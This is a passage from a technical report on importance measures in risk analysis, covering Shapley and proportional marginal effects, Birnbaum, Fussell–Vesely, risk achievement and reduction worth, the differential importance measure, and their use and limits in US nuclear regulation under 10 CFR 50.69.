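Proportional marginal effects separate correlated inputs more sharply than Shapley effects do. Herin and colleagues compared the two measures on a model of a robot arm with four segment lengths and four strongly correlated angles, using 2,000 runs and the nearest-neighbour method. The Shapley effects of the angles ranged from 6% to 10%, and their proportional marginal effects from 5% to 15%. The length of the first segment ranked highest on both measures, with a Shapley effect of 35% and a proportional marginal effect of 48%.

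This sharpness can be misleading when two inputs are almost interchangeable. If X and Z have the same variance and a correlation close to 1, the formulas 10·X + Z and X + 10·Z give nearly the same output in every realistic case. Proportional marginal effects would assign about 99% of the variance to X under the first formula and to Z under the second, whereas Shapley effects would give each input about half under both. Herin and colleagues acknowledge that their testing was limited and regard the two measures as complementary. An analyst can calculate both from the same model runs. An input with a sizeable Shapley effect and a proportional marginal effect of zero matters only through its correlation with others.

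### Shapley scores for a single prediction

Machine-learning practitioners also use the Shapley rule, but to explain a single prediction. If a model predicts an unusually high chance that a loan applicant will default, each of the applicant's features, such as income or debts, gets a Shapley score for its share of the gap between that prediction and the average prediction. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) explain that the two uses differ in the value they assign to a group of inputs. This value is tied to one case when explaining a prediction and is based on variance when measuring overall importance.

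In the $1.4 million draw from the original product model (14 attempts, a success probability of 0.0004 and $250 million per success), log yearly harm is 0.34 above the average. The Shapley scores for this draw are +0.34 for attempts, −0.92 for the success probability and +0.92 for harm per success. The last two cancel, so attempts account for the whole difference in this draw, although they account for only 7% of the variance in log harm. Unlike Shapley effects, these scores can be negative and change from draw to draw. Some studies of AI misuse apply the Shapley rule to the change in estimated harm that AI causes, and those shares don't measure uncertainty either.

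## Birnbaum, Fussell–Vesely, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

Variance, delta and Shapley effects measure how much an input contributes to the uncertainty in a risk estimate. Reliability engineers use four standard measures of a basic event's importance to the risk itself, all derived from one short formula.

### One formula, four measures

Pick one basic event in a fault tree and call its probability p. If the events are independent, the risk R (the probability of the top event) is

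R = a·p + b

The term a·p comes from the cut sets that contain the event, and b from those that don't. An event appears at most once in a minimal cut set, so the formula never contains p² and its graph is a straight line. The risk is b if the event cannot happen (p = 0) and a + b if it is certain (p = 1).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | a | Difference in risk between the event being certain and being impossible |
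| Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) | a·p ÷ R | Fraction of the risk that comes from cut sets containing the event |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | (a + b) ÷ R | Factor by which risk rises if the event is certain |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | R ÷ b | Factor by which risk falls if the event is impossible |

The two worths appear in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the NRC on the containment and other safety functions of nuclear plants. According to *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018), the 1983 report also defined each worth as a difference, which gives a + b − R for achievement and R − b for reduction. These differences add up to a, the Birnbaum importance, which is therefore the distance from the best case to the worst, with the present risk between them.

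Names and conventions vary between publications. Some call RAW the "risk increase factor". *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) defines RRW as b ÷ R instead of R ÷ b, so an RRW of 3 in the table's convention would be 0.33 in that paper.

Two identities link the measures. Since a·p = R − b, dividing by R gives

FV = 1 − b ÷ R = 1 − 1 ÷ RRW

FV and RRW therefore always rank events in the same order. For the other identity, write a + b as R + a·(1 − p) and divide by R:

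RAW = 1 + a·(1 − p) ÷ R = 1 + FV·(1 − p) ÷ p

An analyst who knows p and any one of FV, RAW and RRW can work out the other two without running the model again.

### Why C comes both first and last

In the fault-tree example, the top event happens if A and B both occur, or if C occurs. If we ignore the overlap, R = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.003. For A, a is the probability of B, 0.02, and b is the probability of C, 0.001. For B, a is 0.1 and b is again 0.001. For C, a is 1 because C causes the top event by itself, and b is 0.002, the probability that A and B both occur.

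| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | FV | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 34 | 3 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.33 | 334 | 1.5 |

C ranks last on FV and RRW because it is rare. It produces only a third of the risk, so eliminating it would leave two thirds. It ranks first on Birnbaum and RAW because both measures compare the risk with and without the event happening, however unlikely the event is. C causes the top event by itself, whereas A causes it only if B also happens, which has a 2% chance.

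A and B tie on FV and RRW because their failures belong to the same cut set, and preventing either failure eliminates it. B scores much higher on Birnbaum importance and RAW because losing B leaves only A, which fails one time in ten, while losing A leaves the more reliable B.

RAW usually ranks events much as Birnbaum does, since it depends on a·(1 − p) and 1 − p is close to 1 for an unlikely event. Unlike RRW, though, RAW has a ceiling. Vrbanić and colleagues point out that it can't exceed 1 ÷ p, which is 10 for A, 50 for B and 1,000 for C. RAW can't be huge for a component that fails often, because the present risk estimate already includes those failures.

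### What each measure is for

Vesely and colleagues used RRW to choose improvements, since it identifies the features whose improvement could most reduce the risk, and RAW to decide which features most need reliability assurance and maintenance to keep the risk at its present level. In the example, a manager with money for an upgrade should look first at A and B, because a perfect fix to either would cut the risk by two thirds. If the concern is slipping standards, C should come first, because the low risk estimate depends on C staying rare.

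RAW also describes the risk while a component is out of service. If B is a safeguard that technicians take offline for repairs, the probability of the top event rises from 0.003 to 0.101 until they put it back, the factor of 34 in the table. RRW and FV give only an upper limit on what an improvement can achieve, since no real upgrade makes a failure impossible.

For a realistic upgrade, Birnbaum importance is more useful. Risk is linear in p, so multiplying a by the change in p gives the exact change in risk, however large the change. If more frequent testing lowered the probability of B from 0.02 to 0.015, the risk would fall by 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or a sixth of the total. An analyst can compare this benefit with the cost of the tests.

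Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, also suggest using Birnbaum importance to plan data collection. An analyst can start with rough probabilities, calculate the measure and then look for better data mostly on the events that score highest. This saves effort on events that hardly affect the risk estimate, but it does not account for how uncertain each rough probability is.

Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the event's own probability, because a contains only the probabilities of other events. Haugen and Rausand write that one may regard this as a weakness. Laitonen and Niemelä, of Finland's nuclear safety regulator, treat it as a strength in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*. They object to the common practice of classifying components by FV and RAW together, because once p is known, either measure determines the other. They recommend plotting Birnbaum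 importance against failure probability instead. One axis then shows how reliable the component is, and the other shows how much safety margin the rest of the system would have if it failed. Multiplying the two values gives a·p, the part of the risk that depends on the event. A and B would lie on the same line of equal risk (0.002) but far apart, because A is an unreliable component with a good backup and B is a more reliable one with a poor backup.

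Their example is a water line with a pipe, a valve and a pump, any of which can stop the flow by failing. The pipe fails with probability 0.00001 and the pump with probability 0.01. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel cuts the system's failure probability from about 0.01 to 0.00002. The first pump's Birnbaum importance falls from 1 to 0.0011 because it now has a backup. The pipe's failure probability doesn't change, and its Birnbaum importance stays at 1. Yet its FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to about 47,000, because both are ratios to the total risk, which has shrunk. FV can show an engineer what dominates the remaining risk, but not whether the system has become safer.

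A high RAW can also show that a system relies on a single line of defence. Vrbanić and colleagues compare making a component more reliable with giving it a backup. In the fault-tree example, halving the probability of C lowers the total risk to 0.0025, and so does adding a backup that fails half the time. But C's RAW rises to about 401 in the first case and falls to about 201 in the second, so the backup leaves the system less exposed if the estimate for C is too optimistic.

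Regulators combine the measures with cut-offs. In one example from the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a component falls in the high-significance category if its FV exceeds 0.005 and its RAW exceeds 2. A, B and C would all meet both criteria.

### Criticality importance, and when the identities fail

The identity FV = 1 − 1 ÷ RRW relies on cut sets rarely occurring together. Haugen and Rausand define FV as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has. This includes cases where a cut set that does not contain the event has also occurred, so removing the event would not have prevented the top event.

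Criticality importance leaves those cases out. It is Birnbaum importance multiplied by p ÷ R, with the overlaps included. Haugen and Rausand interpret it as the probability that the event caused the top event, given that the top event happened. They recommend it for setting repair priorities, because repairing a component that caused a failure gets the system working again. Borgonovo notes that economists call this quantity elasticity.

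With the original probabilities, A's FV and criticality importance both round to 0.67. If A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5 instead, the exact risk is 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.625. A and B occur together with probability 0.25, so A's FV is 0.25 ÷ 0.625 = 0.4. But if A were impossible, the risk would fall only to 0.5, so 1 − 1 ÷ RRW is 0.2, which is also A's criticality importance. The two measures differ because C occurs in half of the cases in which A and B both do. The identity for RAW also fails, giving 1.4 instead of the correct 1.2, and is also exact if criticality importance replaces FV. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, discuss FV and "fractional contribution", the fraction of the risk that would disappear without the event, as separate measures.

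Probabilities this high are unusual in a fault tree for a nuclear plant, but calculating RAW requires setting p to 1. With C certain, adding the cut set probabilities gives a calculated probability of 1.002. The correct procedure is to mark C as true and simplify the tree again, which gives exactly 1. The error is trivial here, but it grows when several events are set to 1 at once. In Borgonovo's example, a component has three failure modes, and setting two of them to 1 gives a calculated probability above 2. Laitonen and Niemelä warn that some software skips the simplification.

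Approximations can affect the other measures too. In 2005, Epstein and Rauzy solved a nuclear plant model with both cut sets and binary decision diagrams, which evaluate the tree's logic without adding up cut sets. They criticised the cut-set calculation for ignoring overlaps and dropping very unlikely cut sets. Borgonovo reworked their results for 20 basic events. One event's share of the 20 events' total criticality importance was 11% with the diagrams and 6% with the cut sets.

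Dependence between events causes a more serious problem. Suppose the same crew maintains both safeguards, so that finding A failed raises the chance that B has failed from 0.02 to 0.1. The risk with A failed is then 0.101, but an analyst who sets A's probability to 1 and leaves B at 0.02 would get 0.021. Vrbanić and colleagues derive the relation between RAW and RRW from the rules of conditional probability, without assuming independence, so it still holds if both measures use the correct conditional risks. For finding those risks, Borgonovo cites advice to update every affected event, consider whether operators could recover the failed component, and check for changes in common-cause failures and in how often accidents begin.

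Risk is no longer a linear function of a probability when several events share it. If A and B are identical valves with the same failure probability q, the risk is q² + 0.001. Halving q would cut the first term by three quarters, whereas halving the probability of A alone would cut it by half.

RAW also has no clear meaning for an event measured as a frequency, such as the number of times a year a plant loses outside power. A frequency can exceed 1, so setting it to 1 doesn't make the event certain the way setting a probability to 1 does. Birnbaum importance is still defined for a frequency, but its units differ from those for a probability, so the two can't be ranked together. FV and RRW avoid both problems because they only require setting the frequency to zero.

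### A chain of necessary steps

In the product model, setting any one of the three inputs to zero makes yearly harm zero, so each input has b = 0, an FV of 1 and an infinite RRW. The same is true of every step in any model with a single chain of necessary steps, whatever their probabilities.

Fussell–Vesely (FV) values can add up to more than 1, because each cut set counts once for every event in it, so they can't be read as shares of a total. They add up to 3 in the product model and to 1.67 in the fault-tree example. A claim that one step accounts for 100% of the modelled harm may be correct, but it is equally correct for every other step in the chain.

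RAW and Birnbaum importance can still distinguish between the probabilities in a chain. Suppose a successful attack requires a break-in, with probability 0.1, and then avoiding detection, with probability 0.01, which gives the product model's median success probability of 0.001. With the other inputs at their medians, yearly harm is $1 million. It would be $10 million if every break-in succeeded, and $100 million if no attacker were detected. The RAWs are therefore 10 and 100, the highest values possible for those probabilities. Detection ranks first because it stops 99% of the attacks that reach it, compared with 90% for the defences against break-ins, so losing it would do the most damage. This makes RAW a reasonable guide to which barrier to protect, but it doesn't show which would be easiest to improve. RAW can't rank the number of attempts or the harm per success, because they have no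 natural maximum.

Once the model has a second route to harm, FV can rank the routes, though not the steps within them. If theft by insiders added $500,000 a year, each step in the outside attack would have an FV of 0.67 and each step in the insider route would have an FV of 0.33.

### Groups of events and the differential importance measure

Many decisions affect several basic events at once. A new maintenance contract might change the reliability of every pump in a plant, and a single pump may have separate basic events for failing to start and failing to keep running. The standard measures are hard to apply to such groups. A and B each have an FV of 0.67, and the FV of the pair is also 0.67, because both belong to the same cut set. If they were alternatives in different cut sets, their FVs would add up. The RAW of the pair is about 333, since the top event is certain if both occur. This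 can't be calculated from their separate RAWs of 7 and 34, so the analyst has to run the model again. Borgonovo argues that Birnbaum and criticality importance have no valid version for groups, because a partial derivative describes a change in only one variable.

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed the differential importance measure, or DIM, to deal with this. It is the fraction of a small total change in risk that comes from the change in one event's probability:

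DIM of event j = aj·dpj ÷ (sum of a·dp over all events)

Here dpj is the small change in the probability of event j. The DIMs of all the events add up to 1, and the DIM of any group of events is the sum of its members' DIMs. Adding the DIMs of a component's basic events therefore gives the component's DIM without extra model runs.

The analyst has to specify how the probabilities change. The table gives the DIMs for the fault-tree example if all three probabilities change by the same amount, if they change by the same percentage, and under an invented maintenance plan that lowers A's probability by 0.01, B's by 0.001 and C's by 0.0001.

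| Event | Same amount | Same percentage | Maintenance plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

If every probability changes by the same amount, the DIM ranks events in the same order as Birnbaum importance does. If every probability changes by the same percentage, the order matches that of criticality importance, and also that of FV when overlaps are negligible. Borgonovo concludes that to rank events by Birnbaum importance is to assume implicitly that every probability changes by the same amount. This is hard to believe in the fault-tree example, where a change of 0.001 would double the probability of C but alter that of A by only 1%. The assumption can greatly change the ranking. For the 20 events in the nuclear model, the equal-amount and equal-percentage rankings had a correlation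 of −0.32 on a score that gives most weight to the top places, although Borgonovo had to invent the events' probabilities to calculate it.

In the product model, changing each input by the same percentage gives each a DIM of one third. These values sum to 1, unlike the three FVs of 1, but they still don't rank the inputs. Changing each input by the same amount would make no sense, since the inputs have different units.

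The DIM applies only to small changes. Halving the probability of either A or B would lower the risk by 0.001, but halving both would lower it by 0.0015, not 0.002, because each improvement leaves less risk for the other to remove. *Accounting for components interactions in the differential importance measure* (Zio and Podofillini, 2006) extends the measure to include such interactions.

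## How US nuclear regulation uses importance measures

Nuclear plants in the United States can use Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) to decide which equipment needs the strictest quality controls. Section 50.69 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the NRC adopted in November 2004, allows this. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the standard procedure for applying the rule, *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (NEI 00-04, 2005). The NRC endorsed the procedure for trial use, with some clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006).

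### Why regulators rank components

A plant's probabilistic risk assessment estimates two rates. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year in which the reactor core overheats and suffers severe fuel damage. Large early release frequency is the expected number of large releases of radioactive material per year that happen before emergency measures can protect people nearby. Analysts calculate importance separately for each rate. A valve that seals the containment building, for example, may do nothing to prevent core damage, but its failure could turn a contained accident into a large release.

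US regulators originally classified equipment without using such models. They chose a set of accidents that every plant had to withstand and called the equipment needed to withstand them safety-related. This equipment gets "special treatment", which is qualification, testing, documentation and quality assurance beyond normal industrial practice. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, risk assessments later showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affects safety and that some equipment outside this category is important to it.

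Relaxing special treatment for a pump would save money, but the effect on risk is hard to calculate because there may be no data on how much more often a pump fails if the plant buys an ordinary commercial model and keeps fewer records. Importance measures show how much such an increase in failures could affect total risk. If a component has an FV of 0.005, tripling its failure probability raises total risk by only 1% (0.005 × 2). If its RAW is below 2, total risk would less than double even if the component were certain to fail.

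### Four safety classes

Section 50.69 keeps the old division and adds a second one based on risk, which gives four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC:

| Class | Safety-related | Safety-significant | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Yes | Special treatment continues |
| RISC-2 | No | Yes | The plant must ensure the functions that the ranking relies on |
| RISC-3 | Yes | No | Broader, less detailed requirements replace special treatment |
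| RISC-4 | No | No | No replacement requirements |

Most of the potential savings are in RISC-3. The eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the online text of the rule, lists the requirements that no longer apply to this class, including the formal quality assurance programme and the special qualification of electrical equipment for harsh conditions. The plant must still inspect and test RISC-3 equipment and correct faults. The NRC expects the equipment to keep working, though with less assurance than before, and the rule does not allow a plant to remove it.

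Plants can choose whether to use the rule and for which systems, but they have to classify every component in a chosen system. This ensures that they consider all of the system's functions.

### How one valve scores

The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline includes a worked example for valve A, one of three similar valves, A, B and C. The risk model has six basic events for valve A, three of which are common-cause failures, where a single cause disables several valves together.

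| Event | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| A fails to stay closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
| A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | 54 |
| A and B both fail to open | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
| A and C both fail to open | 0.0006 | 4.9 |

A component becomes a candidate for the safety-significant category if it exceeds any of three cut-offs:

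- The FVs of all its events add up to more than 0.005.
- The highest RAW among its individual events is more than 2.
- The highest RAW among its common-cause events is more than 20.

Valve A exceeds two of the thresholds. Its FVs add up to 0.0108, although no single event reaches 0.005, and the common-cause failure of all three valves has a RAW of 54. Valve A's highest individual RAW is only 1.7 because valves B and C can usually perform its function. The common-cause result makes B and C candidates too.

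The identity between FV and RAW also gives the failure probabilities used to calculate these scores. Valve A fails to open about 0.3% of the time, and all three valves fail together about 0.0075% of the time. The joint failure is nearly 40 times less likely but contributes twice as much to the risk.

The Nuclear Energy Institute took the cut-offs of 0.005 and 2 from earlier applications that regulators had accepted. It set a higher cut-off for common-cause failures because their RAW measures the loss of two or more lines of equipment at once.

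Software can underestimate RAW because, to save time, it drops cut sets with very low frequencies. Suppose a program drops a cut set with a frequency of 1 in 100 billion per year, and the set contains an event with a probability of one in a million. If that event were certain, the cut set's frequency would be 1 in 100,000 per year, which could by itself double a typical plant's core damage frequency. The guideline therefore warns that RAWs calculated from a stored list of cut sets may be too low, and recommends solving the whole model again in some cases.

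### What it takes to be rated low

Valve A stays in the safety-significant category because no later step can override a high score from the main risk model. That model covers accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running at power. A component that scores below all three cut-offs has to pass several more checks.

The first check is a set of sensitivity studies. The analyst recalculates the scores with all human error probabilities at their 95th percentiles and then at their 5th, and does the same for common-cause failures. In another run, the analyst assumes no equipment is out of service for maintenance. These runs can reveal importance that the model's assumptions hide. If operators in the model almost always start a backup pump by hand, for example, the main pump will look unimportant. If human errors instead account for most of the total risk, they lower every component's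 FV.

The plant's operator must also consider fires, earthquakes, other external hazards such as floods, and accidents during shutdown. If the operator has a risk model for a hazard, it applies the same cut-offs. Otherwise it uses a simpler screening method and treats all equipment that the method relies on as safety-significant. Operators with more complete models can therefore relax the treatment of more equipment.

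The procedure then combines the scores from the different models, weighting each score by its model's share of core damage frequency. Suppose a valve has an FV of 0.002 in the main model, which accounts for 90% of core damage frequency, and 0.03 in the fire model, which accounts for the other 10%. Its combined FV is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0048. The valve's FV exceeds the cut-off in the fire model, but its combined FV does not, so an expert panel decides how to classify it.

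Safety-related equipment must also pass a defence-in-depth check, which does not use the importance scores. Analysts assume that the component and any identical low-rated ones have failed, then work out what would still function. The required backup depends on how often the accident is expected. For an event expected more than once in ten years, such as a reactor trip, the plant needs either two other systems with built-in redundancy or at least three separate lines of equipment. For a large pipe break, expected less than once in a thousand years, one redundant automatic system is enough. In the guideline's example, low-pressure core spray pumps pass because boiling water reactors have several other ways to supply water to the core.

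Finally, the expert panel reviews the results. It needs expertise in plant operation, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and risk assessment. It can decide by simple majority. The panel can move a component from low to high significance if operating experience or defence in depth justifies it. It can't vote to lower a high score from the main model, but it can send the component back for a new evaluation if the analysts misrepresented what the component does.

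### Checking the effect on total risk

The cut-offs apply to one component at a time, but a plant may relax the treatment of hundreds at once. Suppose 200 components appear in separate cut sets and each has an FV of 0.004. Tripling the failure probability of any one would raise total risk by 0.8%, but tripling all 200 probabilities would multiply total risk by 2.6. When components back each other up, the increases in their failure probabilities multiply. In the fault-tree example, tripling the probabilities of both A and B makes their joint failure nine times as likely.

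The procedure therefore includes a sensitivity study that multiplies the failure probabilities of all the low-rated components at once, typically by three to five. The resulting increases in core damage frequency and large early release frequency must stay within the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's general guide to using risk assessment for plant changes.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC judges a change by how much it adds to risk and how high the plant's total risk already is. An increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. An increase between that and 1 in 100,000 per year may be acceptable if the total is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for large early release frequency are ten times lower. The change must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins,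 and the plant's operator must monitor its effects.

If the combined study exceeds the limits, the Nuclear Energy Institute suggests that the plant lower the FV cut-off, for example to 0.0025, and rank the components again. The institute considers it extremely unlikely that a whole group of components would deteriorate by such a large factor at the same time, because staff would notice the extra failures and correct the cause.

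The NRC adds that risk models usually leave out common-cause failures that affect several systems, as well as known forms of gradual degradation. The study would not show whether relaxed treatment made these more likely, so the procedure relies on later monitoring to detect them.

### Feedback from operating data

The plant has to review its equipment failures, design changes and risk model at least once every two refuelling outages. Under the guideline, it investigates any group of RISC-3 components with more than twice the expected number of failures. The aim is to act before failure rates rise by the factor of three to five assumed in the combined study.

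The NRC points out that this is hard to do for equipment that rarely fails. Suppose a group of valves is expected to have 0.2 failures per review period. A single failure would exceed the trigger, and chance alone would cause at least one failure in about 18% of periods. Yet if the true failure rate tripled, about 55% of periods would still pass without a failure. It would take many periods of monitoring to distinguish real deterioration from chance.

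Because FV and RAW are ratios to total risk, a component can also cross a cut-off after a model update only because the rest of the plant has become safer. For updates, the guideline uses absolute importance, which is the total frequency multiplied by FV or by (RAW − 1). A component rated low keeps that rating if only its relative scores have risen.

In August 2023, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, asked the NRC to approve a method that uses absolute cut-offs for the initial classification of pipes, tanks and other parts that hold pressure. One criterion is a contribution to core damage frequency of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year. At a plant with a total of 1 in 100,000 per year, that would allow an FV of up to 0.1, which is 20 times the usual cut-off, though the method has other criteria. In 2025, Ferrante, an EPRI programme manager, sent the NRC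 a response to a question about how the method accounts for high-consequence scenarios.

### The Maintenance Rule

The NRC's Maintenance Rule, section 50.65, requires plants to monitor whether their maintenance is effective. Under the industry guideline NUMARC 93-01, an expert panel uses importance measures to identify risk-significant equipment. The usual criteria are a risk reduction worth above 1.005, a RAW above 2, or membership in the cut sets that account for 90% of core damage frequency. A risk reduction worth of 1.005 corresponds to an FV of 1 − 1 ÷ 1.005, or about 0.005, so two of the three criteria nearly match those in the section 50.69 procedure.

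A high rank under the Maintenance Rule leads to closer monitoring of a component, while a low rank under section 50.69 removes requirements, so wrongly ranking a component low has more serious consequences under section 50.69. RISC-3 and RISC-4 equipment is exempt from the Maintenance Rule, except for the duty to assess risk before maintenance work. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends monitoring safety-significant equipment as under the Maintenance Rule, but counting every functional failure, including those that maintenance could not have prevented.

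### The South Texas precedent and later adoption

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, provided the precedent for section 50.69. In 2001 the NRC exempted it from many special treatment requirements for equipment that the plant itself had ranked low. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components*, a regulatory analysis, considered continuing with exemptions as an alternative to a new rule. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety had already raised concerns about importance rankings in a February 2000 letter.

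The industry later tried to make the rule's use routine. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industrywide Coordinated Licensing of 10 CFR 50.69* describes a joint effort to have all sites apply and to streamline their applications. A plant that applies may still classify only a few systems, so the number of approvals would overstate how much equipment has changed category. The NRC's inspection procedure *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2021), in effect since January 2022, requires inspectors to check that a plant's programme matches what the agency approved.

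In its 2005 guideline, the institute predicted that relaxed treatment would cause little or no net increase in risk. The rule was then less than a year old, and the institute based its prediction on the procedure's safeguards rather than on experience with reclassified equipment. The failure records that plants now have to keep are a better test of the prediction, though a slow one for reliable equipment because it rarely fails.

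### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Section 50.69 had not changed by July 2026, when the eCFR still listed only the 2004 notice as its source. The larger change so far is Part 53, a new licensing framework that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and leaves the older routes, Parts 50 and 52, in place.

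Risk assessment has a larger role under Part 53. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as largely complementary under the older routes but central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning under the new one. Applicants also propose their own risk metrics, which matters for designs that don't fit the existing definitions. In some molten-salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid, so damage to overheated solid fuel is not a useful measure of an accident.

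Applicants' importance rankings will depend on the metric. A filter that traps radioactive material might rank near the top if the metric is the dose to people nearby, and last if it is the frequency of fuel overheating. Current US plants all calculate importance for the same two rates, so their rankings at least measure the same thing. Designs licensed under Part 53 may not share metrics in this way.

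A broader proposal could also change the older framework. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a proposed rule, issued on 1 July 2026, that combines 17 measures and covers Part 50, which contains section 50.69. The measures include changes to quality assurance and risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If that version relaxed quality requirements for all safety-related equipment, plants would gain less from ranking a component low under section 50.69.

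The first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the executive order was narrower. It allows applicants to use test data and analyses from federal demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Applicants must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety.

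## How component rankings mislead

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a standing panel of outside experts, described the weaknesses of the rankings used in section 50.69 more than four years before the NRC adopted the rule. The Commission had asked the committee to evaluate the importance measures under consideration and recommend alternatives where appropriate. In a letter to the NRC's chairman on 11 February 2000, the committee replied that decisions are best based on their effect on core damage frequency or large early release frequency, and that importance measures are a substitute when that effect is not easy to calculate.

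The committee listed three limitations. Analysts usually score components one at a time, but a decision may affect a group of components, and the group can matter even if no single member does. Gaps and weaknesses in the risk model distort the scores. The cut-offs between high and low significance vary from one application to another, and their relation to the two frequencies is unknown.

### Hazards that the model omits or exaggerates

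Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) are both ratios to total risk, so a change anywhere in the model can change every component's score. Suppose the analyst who built the fault-tree example forgot about earthquakes, which cause the top event with a probability of 0.003. Adding them doubles the total risk to 0.006 and changes the scores for A, although nothing about A has changed:

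| Measure for A | Earthquakes omitted | Earthquakes at 0.003 | Earthquakes at 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| RAW | 7 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Birnbaum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An overcautious estimate distorts the scores in the same way. If the true probability of the earthquake is 0.0003 and the analyst enters 0.003 to be safe, A appears to contribute a third of the risk instead of 61%. If another component has an FV of 0.0075 before the analyst adds earthquakes, the true probability would lower it to 0.0068, still above the usual cut-off of 0.005, but the cautious one would lower it to 0.0038. The plant could then relax the controls on equipment that should have kept them.

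An earlier ACRS letter, *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), gives a similar example. A dangerous event happens once in 100 years, and the only protection against it fails one time in 100, so the core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year. The protection system has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 100. Adding an earthquake risk of 1 in 1,000 per year cuts these to 0.09 and 10. The committee warned that models of fires, shutdown accidents and human error were less developed than models of ordinary equipment failures, and might contain many overly conservative assumptions.

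The section 50.69 procedure scores each hazard separately before combining the results, which keeps a large earthquake estimate from hiding the other hazards. Birnbaum importance also avoids this distortion because it measures an absolute change in risk.

### Components that matter together

Suppose ten components each have an FV of 0.004, below the cut-off of 0.005. If they belong to separate cut sets, together they account for 4% of the risk. If all ten belong to the same cut sets, the group accounts for only 0.4%. *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998) lists this as a known problem, since there is no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group. The differential importance measure does add up across a group, but only for small changes.

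RAW can be just as misleading for redundant equipment. Suppose the top event happens if two pumps both fail or from other causes with a combined probability of 0.02. Each pump fails independently with a probability of 0.01, so the total risk is 0.0001 + 0.02 = 0.0201. Each pump has an FV just under 0.005 and a RAW of 1.5, which is below the usual cut-off of 2. A plant that ranked the pumps one at a time could relax the controls on both, even though losing both would make the top event certain and multiply the risk by about 50.

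Common-cause failures make the loss of both pumps more likely. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a faulty batch of bearings. The probability of losing both pumps rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006, and the total risk to 0.0206. A pump's FV is 0.004 if the analyst counts only its independent failures and 0.029 if the analyst also counts the shared ones. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the RiskSpectrum software, treat the choice as an open question because a shared failure also disables other components. RiskSpectrum currently counts only the independent failures.

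The RAW of a pump also depends on why it is out of service. If technicians have taken it apart for planned maintenance, the other pump still has a 1% chance of failing, so the total risk is 0.03 and the RAW is 1.5. If the pump has failed for an unknown reason, there is a 6% chance that the other has failed too, and the RAW is 3.8. In 1999, the ACRS questioned whether analysts properly accounted for such dependence when calculating RAW for hundreds of components.

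### What the calculation leaves out

The section 50.69 guideline warns that truncation, the discarding of very unlikely cut sets, can make RAW too low. In the extreme case, a program drops every cut set that contains an event, and the event's calculated RAW is 1, as if its occurrence would not raise the risk. The analyst can avoid this by setting the event to true and generating the cut sets again.

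Low-probability cut sets can also matter when there are enough of them. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy (2010) imagine a program that keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of one in a billion each and drops a million with a probability of one in 100 billion each. Together, the dropped sets carry ten times as much risk as the ones it keeps.

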